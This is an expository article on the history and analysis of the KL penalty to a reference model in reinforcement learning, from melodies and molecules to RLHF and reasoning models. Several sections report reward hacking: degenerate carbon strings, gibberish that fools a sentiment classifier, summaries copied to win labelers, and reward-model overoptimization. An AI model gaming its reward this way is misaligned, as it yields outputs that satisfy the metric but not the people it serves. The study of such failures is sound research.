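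The developers tested the reward on a smaller model with 7 billion parameters. It kept the model's reasoning in one language, whereas without it the model mixed languages more and more as training went on. With the reward, accuracy in mathematics was about the same and results in programming were slightly worse. The developers accepted the loss because users prefer reasoning they can read.

*Think Natively* (2025) extends the idea to models that reason in many languages. It rewards a model for reasoning in the language of the question and for agreeing with its own reasoning in English. The second reward addresses a gap in DeepSeek's formula, which counts words in the right language without checking what they mean.

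## Experiments with the KL penalty to a reference model

The KL penalty combines a fluency reward with an entropy bonus, which discourages the model from writing the same probable, high-scoring text over and over. Developers now use it widely in training from human feedback, but the first experiments with it were on melodies and drug molecules.

### Melodies

Jaques and colleagues started from a small network that they had trained by likelihood on 30,000 songs to predict the next note. Its melodies wandered, and 63% of the notes belonged to stretches that repeated one note too often. They turned rules from a textbook on melody into a reward, for example for staying in key and for repeating short themes, with a penalty of 100 points for excessive repetition. Because such rules describe good music only partly, their method, Sequence Tutor, also kept a frozen copy of the network as the reference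 model $\rho$ and maximized

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]}{c}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho).$$

Multiplying by $c$ gives the usual KL-penalty objective with $\beta=c$. For melodies they chose $c=0.5$.

They used Q-learning, in which a network estimates the total reward that will follow each possible next note. One version added only a fluency reward, the reference model's log-probability. Two others, Ψ-learning and G-learning, used the full KL penalty. In Ψ-learning, the network's estimates include the reference model's log-probabilities. In G-learning, the network learns only a correction, and the program multiplies it by the reference model's probabilities whenever it picks a note.

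| Share of notes or melodic leaps | Likelihood | Fluency reward | KL penalty, Ψ-learning | KL penalty, G-learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excessively repeated notes | 63.3% | 0.0% | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| Notes in a short theme | 5.9% | 75.7% | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Leaps that resolve | 77.2% | 91.1% | 90.0% | 52.2% |
| Notes out of key | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 28.7% |

A fourth network also started from the likelihood-trained weights but trained on the rules alone. By the end of training, the reference model, which had learned from real songs, gave this network's notes an average log-probability of −3.65. That is a probability of about 0.026 per note, which is what a uniform distribution over the network's 38 actions would give each one. The three anchored networks kept higher log-probabilities over three million training steps.

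Jaques and colleagues collected 192 ratings from people who compared pairs of melodies. Listeners significantly preferred all three anchored models to the likelihood-trained one. Nobody rated melodies from the rules-only model, so the evidence that leaving out the anchor does harm comes from the log-probabilities. Listeners rated the fluency-reward and Ψ-learning versions about equally, although only the Ψ-learning version had an entropy bonus. This may be because Jaques and colleagues generated the fluency-reward melodies by sampling notes at random from the model's estimates, which restored some variety.

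### Molecules

Chemists can write a molecule as a string of characters in a notation called SMILES, so a network can learn to write molecules the same way it learns to write text. When Jaques and colleagues applied Sequence Tutor to this task, the share of strings that described a possible molecule rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but the average score for resemblance to known drugs fell from 0.678 to 0.417 because the model wrote simpler molecules.

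The reference model did not prevent metric exploitation on this task. The generator learned to earn reward by writing the single letter N or a long chain of carbon atoms, and the researchers had to add penalties for both by hand. Carbon is a very likely character in the training data, so the KL penalty for writing more of it was small. The researchers did not run a version without the reference model for comparison.

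Olivecrona, Blaschke and colleagues (2017), in *Molecular De-Novo Design through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to do without such handwritten rules. They defined a target for the log-probability of each molecule, the reference model's log-probability plus a multiple $\sigma$ of its score, and trained on the squared distance from it:

$$\big(\log\rho(y)+\sigma\, r(y)-\log\pi(y)\big)^2 .$$

This looks unlike a KL penalty but produces the same training steps. For a sampled molecule, the gradient of the loss is

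$$-2\,\big(\sigma\, r(y)+\log\rho(y)-\log\pi(y)\big)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

Averaged over the model's own samples, this is −2 times the gradient of $\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\rho)$. Lowering the loss therefore raises the KL-penalty objective, with $\beta=1/\sigma$.

Their first test is the cleanest comparison of anchors in this early work. The score was 1 for a valid molecule without sulphur, 0 for an invalid string and −1 for a molecule with sulphur. All models started from the same reference model and trained for 1,000 steps.

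| | Reference model | Score alone | Score and fluency reward | Squared loss (KL penalty) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid strings | 94% | 98% | 98% | 95% |
| Strings without sulphur | 66% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Average molecular weight | 371 | 585 | 232 | 367 |
| Average number of rotatable bonds | 5.4 | 30.0 | 2.8 | 5.4 |

When trained on the score alone, the model wrote long strings of the letter C, which are always valid and never contain sulphur. A supervised start did not prevent this. With the fluency reward, the model stopped writing such strings but produced small, simple molecules, as one would expect from a reward based on a string's total log-probability, which favors short outputs. The model trained with the squared loss scored as well as the score-only model, and its molecules had nearly the same average properties as the reference model's.

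In theory, adding a suitable entropy bonus to the fluency reward gives the KL penalty. But Olivecrona and colleagues found that an entropy bonus made the model write invalid strings, probably because of the bonus's weight or the noise in training.

Another of their tests allows a numerical check of the closed-form optimum. They rewarded similarity to the painkiller celecoxib, after removing celecoxib and 1,803 similar molecules from the reference model's training data. The new reference model gave celecoxib a log-probability of −19.2. It gave a close relative, which lacks one methyl group and has a similarity of 0.87, a log-probability of −15.2. The score was twice the similarity minus one, and $\sigma$ was 15, so the targets were

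$$-19.2+15\times1=-4.2\qquad\text{and}\qquad -15.2+15\times0.74=-4.1 .$$

The formula predicts nearly equal shares for the two molecules, and after 1,000 steps each made up about a third of the output. This check is rarely possible with text, because nobody can list the best outputs.

The method is still in use. *Uncertainty-aware reinforcement learning for chemical language models* (2026) builds on REINVENT4, an open-source molecule design program that adds the reference model's log-probability to the score in the same way to keep the molecules chemically plausible.

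### Conversations

In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained chatbots on rewards computed from users' reactions, such as cheerful words, laughter and longer conversations, and on a reward for asking questions. The training data were 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 earlier chatbots, and the model could not try out new replies as it learned.

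When an algorithm learns from fixed data, its reward estimates are least reliable for replies that the data hardly cover. It looks for the reply with the highest estimated reward, so it tends to choose replies whose value it has overestimated. The KL penalty discourages such replies, because the reference model usually assigns them low probability.

Ninety paid raters talked with the bots and scored them from 1 to 7. Every model in the table started from a likelihood-trained network.

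| Training | Quality | Fluency | Relatedness to the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 1.87 | 2.36 | 1.91 |
| KL penalty, Q-learning | 2.38 | 3.24 | 2.38 |
| KL penalty, Ψ-learning | 2.33 | 3.73 | 2.31 |

The bot trained on reward alone asked a question in every turn, always used the maximum of 30 tokens, and wrote phrases such as "where did you say to me?" The bots with a KL penalty wrote plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful, which also earned reward.

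These fluency ratings are direct evidence about readability, and the gain of up to 1.37 points is larger than the margins of error. But the best fluency score in the table is only about the middle of the scale. When Jaques and colleagues compared their bots with the reference model, the trained bots drew more positive reactions but did not get higher quality ratings. The penalty kept reinforcement learning from ruining the model, but training on the reward added little that raters valued.

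### Human preferences

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to large language models at OpenAI. They used GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. People chose the best of four texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning maximized

$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\rho(y\mid x)},$$

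where $x$ is the prompt. Averaged over the model's outputs, the last term is $\beta$ times the KL divergence. It covers the whole response, whereas the dialogue experiment charged the penalty word by word. The totals are the same, because the log-ratio of a text is the sum of the log-ratios of its words, but charging by the word gives the algorithm more information about which words were unusual.

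They set $\beta$ in two ways. For summaries they fixed it at 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for posts from the discussion site Reddit. They found, however, that runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds could end at very different distances from the reference model. For some experiments they therefore chose the distance and let the program adjust $\beta$:

$$e_t=\mathrm{clip}\Big(\frac{\mathrm{KL}_t-\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big),\qquad \beta_{t+1}=\beta_t\,(1+0.1\,e_t).$$

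If the target is 10 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms) and the model has drifted to 15, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. It keeps rising until the model moves back toward the target. They used a target of 10 nats for cheerful story continuations and 6 for descriptive ones.

To show what the penalty prevents, they trained a model without it to write positive continuations, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. For three different story openings, all the sample continuations were the same: "!! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated them as 99.97% likely to be positive. A second model, trained with an entropy bonus instead of the penalty, wrote more varied gibberish, such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and got the same average score. Both models began from a network trained on ordinary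 prose, so neither a supervised start nor an entropy bonus kept the text readable in these runs.

People preferred continuations from the model trained with the penalty to the original model's in 88% of comparisons for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Ziegler and colleagues asked the labelers to judge style and relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent. They call the penalty part of the definition of the task.

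The penalty did not stop exploits that read well. The summarizers learned to copy whole sentences from the source. Copies made up 71% of the sentences in summaries of Reddit posts and 98% in summaries of news articles. Labelers preferred these summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of posts and 84% of articles. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labelers used copying as a quick test of accuracy. Copying is fluent, and the original model already did it some of the time, so the penalty for copying more was modest.

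A bug showed the same limit more starkly. One night it reversed the sign of the reward, while the KL penalty still kept the model near natural language. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, so the model learned to write only that, whatever the prompt. Without a working penalty, a reversed reward would normally have produced gibberish. The penalty kept the text readable but did not stop the model from writing what labelers rated lowest.

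### Descent or parallel discovery

The line from Sequence Tutor to training from human feedback is direct, because each paper names its source for the anchor.

| Work | Source named for the anchor | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Jaques and colleagues, Sequence Tutor | KL control | Keep what the model learned from data when the reward is incomplete |
| Olivecrona and colleagues | The melody experiments | Avoid forgetting, and avoid molecules that are too simple |
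| Jaques and colleagues, dialogue | KL control and Sequence Tutor | Avoid overestimating replies that the data do not cover |
| Ziegler and colleagues | Sequence Tutor and the dialogue work | Keep the text varied and coherent, and within the range where the reward model is valid |

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) continued Ziegler and colleagues' work at OpenAI, and in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* they again credit the dialogue work. Olivecrona and colleagues do not seem to have found the idea independently, although they worked in drug discovery and used a different loss. They describe the melody experiments in their introduction and say that their method adopts a similar concept.

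This line of work began with KL control, a branch of stochastic optimal control, which is the mathematics of steering a system whose behavior is partly random. The controller maximizes a reward minus a penalty for departing from a default behavior. In the original Ψ-learning, the default was the controller's own behavior one round earlier. In the original G-learning, it was a uniform choice among all actions, which reduces the penalty to an entropy bonus. Jaques and colleagues instead used a network trained on real data as the default, so a penalty that had served to stabilize learning now served to keep the controller close to that network.

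They saw their method as a departure from earlier work on text. They discuss MIXER, which moved from likelihood to reinforcement learning a few words at a time, and object that its training overwrites what the supervised model had learned. They also discuss reward-augmented maximum likelihood, but do not cite Google's 2016 mixed loss for translation or the work of Paulus and colleagues on summaries.

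The mixed loss therefore looks like a separate answer to the same problem. The fluency rewards that Yuan and colleagues used for questions and Zhang and Lapata used for simplified sentences in 2017 also seem to be parallel work, since Sequence Tutor cites neither paper. Of the early anchors, these rewards are the closest in form to the KL penalty, which only adds an entropy bonus.

Later papers that use the KL penalty did cite work on metric training for the problem of over-optimization. Ziegler and colleagues quote Paulus and colleagues' warning that optimizing a single metric such as ROUGE can harm a model's quality, and take it as a reason to learn rewards from people. Stiennon and colleagues cite the same paper when they report that their own reward model breaks down under heavy optimization.

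### What people prefer as the penalty weakens

Stiennon and colleagues used $\beta=0.05$ when training models to summarize Reddit posts. They included the penalty because it acts as an entropy bonus and keeps the summaries similar to those the reward model was trained on.

Their reward is in log-odds, so one extra point means the reward model predicts that a labeler would prefer the summary at odds of 2.7 to 1. At $\beta=0.05$, that point can offset a drop of up to $1/0.05=20$ nats in the summary's log-probability under the reference model. For a 48-token summary, the longest they allowed, this is about 0.42 nats per token, so each token can be about 1.5 times less likely. Gibberish, in which most words are many times less likely, would need a far larger gain in reward to offset the penalty.

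People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this weight to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. Raters also scored coherence, meaning how easy a summary is to read on its own, and gave every model they rated a high score.

Stiennon and colleagues then trained a series of models with different values of $\beta$ against an earlier version of the reward model, and asked labelers to compare the summaries with human-written ones. As the penalty weakened and the models moved away from the reference model, the summaries first improved and then got worse, while the reward model predicted that they would keep improving. At the weakest penalties, its predictions ran opposite to the labelers' choices. Researchers never ran this kind of sweep for the likelihood weight in summarization, although the labelers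 here judged overall quality and not readability.

The same paper tested how well log-probability under the supervised model predicts which of two summaries labelers prefer. It predicted their preference in 54% to 62% of pairs from supervised models, but did no better than chance on pairs from the models trained on human feedback. The learned reward model was still right on 62% of the latter pairs. As a fluency reward, the reference model's probability is useful for keeping out text that no person would write, but it is a poor guide to which of two readable summaries is better.

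### InstructGPT and the return of the mixed loss

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, the models got worse at some standard language tasks, such as answering questions about a passage. To counter this, the developers tried raising the weight on the KL penalty and, separately, continuing likelihood training on general text from pretraining alongside reinforcement learning.

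The second remedy, the pretraining mix, worked better. It restored the lost scores while reducing the reward only slightly, whereas a stronger KL penalty reduced the reward a great deal and never fully restored the scores. This makes sense because the KL penalty applies to the model's answers to users' instructions, so it has little direct effect on abilities that those instructions rarely require. The pretraining mix adds a likelihood loss on a broad collection of text, which covers many more of those abilities.

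The pretraining mix is a mixed loss, like those in the translation and summarization systems of 2016 and 2017, but its texts are not human answers to the prompts used in reinforcement learning. It is also meant more to preserve abilities than to keep the answers readable.

The KL penalty was still necessary with the pretraining mix in place. When the developers varied the KL weight, human ratings of the answers were poor at 0 and 2 and best around 0.01 and 0.02. The supervised start seemed to matter less. Reinforcement learning gave similar results from several versions of the supervised model, which had trained on the human demonstrations for one or two passes with different amounts of pretraining text mixed in.

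### Whether the penalty does more than early stopping

In the idealized case, a supervised start with early stopping gives the same model as a KL penalty. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) tested whether the two differ in practice. Human ratings would have been too expensive for so many runs, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, instead. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller reward models on these labels. They then used reinforcement learning to maximize the score from a small model while tracking the gold score.

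Without a penalty, the gold score rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. Beyond that distance, more training makes the answers worse by the gold model's standard, although the score that the model is maximizing continues to rise.

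Gao and colleagues then repeated the training with KL penalties of different strengths. The gold score still depended only on the distance. A stronger penalty just made the model settle at a smaller distance, much as stopping the training early would. At a given distance, the penalty raised the score from the small reward model without measurably raising the gold score, which widened the gap between the two. The researchers left the penalty out of all their other experiments.

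This is consistent with the gibberish that Ziegler and colleagues got without a penalty, because they trained for two million samples regardless of output quality. A developer who leaves out the penalty must stop the run at the right distance from the reference model, which is hard to find without a gold model or many human ratings. With a penalty, the model can settle at some distance by itself, though the developer must still choose $\beta$.

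Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be especially sensitive to the training settings. Their algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also limits how far each update moves the model from its previous version, so even their runs without a KL penalty were restrained. They could not explain why this indirect limit seemed to cause less exploitation than an explicit penalty. They also evaluated the outputs with another reward model, whose score does not measure readability. Gibberish that scores well on a small reward model might also score well on a large one.

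*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) refined the law to account for the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. The refined formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance and held both for picking the best of several samples and for reweighting the reference model's probabilities by the reward. More preference data makes the reward model more accurate, so the right distance from the reference model depends on the amount of that data as well as on $\beta$.

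### The case against the penalty

Some developers of reasoning models have dropped the KL penalty. DAPO, a training recipe that ByteDance and Tsinghua University published in 2025, omits it. Its developers argue that a model learning to reason at length will move far from its starting point anyway, so there is no need to restrict the distance.

The closed-form optimum supports them on hard problems. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the reference model would solve a problem once in ten tries. At $\beta=0.05$ the penalty hardly matters, since the optimal model under the penalty would be right almost every time. If the reference model would solve the problem only once in a billion tries, the optimal model is right about 33% of the time at the same $\beta$, and almost never at $\beta=0.1$. The penalty therefore lowers accuracy most on problems the reference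 model rarely solves, where reinforcement learning could help most.

Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, show where in a text the penalty hinders learning. They trained an 85-million-parameter GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step in a fixed format, then used reinforcement learning to extend this to eight digits. Most of the steps were the same as before, so the model could reuse what it had learned. Its errors came at a few positions, which they call critical tokens, where it tended to treat the number as if it were shorter. A mistake there almost always led to a wrong answer.

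At these positions the reference model was much less certain than elsewhere. Despite the paper's title, Vassoyan and colleagues kept the penalty and only weakened it where the reference model was unsure. They multiplied the penalty on each token by a power of the reference model's certainty,

$$J=\frac{H_{\max}-H}{H_{\max}},$$

where $H$ is the entropy of its prediction and $H_{\max}$ the largest possible entropy. Suppose there are 64 possible characters and the reference model is split evenly between two of them. Then $H$ is 1 bit, $H_{\max}$ is 6 bits and $J=0.83$. Raised to the tenth power, this leaves 16% of the penalty. Where the model is certain, $J=1$ and the full penalty applies.

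The new penalty clearly beat the ordinary one on eight-digit sums. With the ordinary penalty, the model began to get a critical token right and then returned to its original probabilities, whereas with the new one it kept the correct choice. CHORD, the mixed loss with word-by-word weights, uses a related idea but bases its weights on the probability of the demonstration's word. Vassoyan and colleagues note that their experiment used a small model on a simple task, and that a reference model can be confidently wrong, so its certainty is an imperfect guide.

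Ziegler and colleagues' reasons for the penalty help explain why training with checkable answers may need it less. One was to keep the model within the range where the reward model's scores are valid. A program that compares an answer with the correct one is valid for any text, so gibberish gets no reward unless it ends in the right answer. Another was to keep the outputs varied, which an entropy bonus or more random sampling can partly do.

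Their remaining reason, coherence, still applies. A checker usually looks only at the final answer, so its score doesn't reward readable reasoning. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with only a very weak KL penalty, became much more accurate, but its reasoning became hard to read.

That result comes from one model, and no one repeated the training with a stronger penalty to see whether the reasoning would have stayed readable. Vassoyan and colleagues could not have detected a loss of readability, since their model wrote in a fixed format. For DeepSeek-R1, the developers instead used two of the older methods, a supervised start and a reward for readable text.
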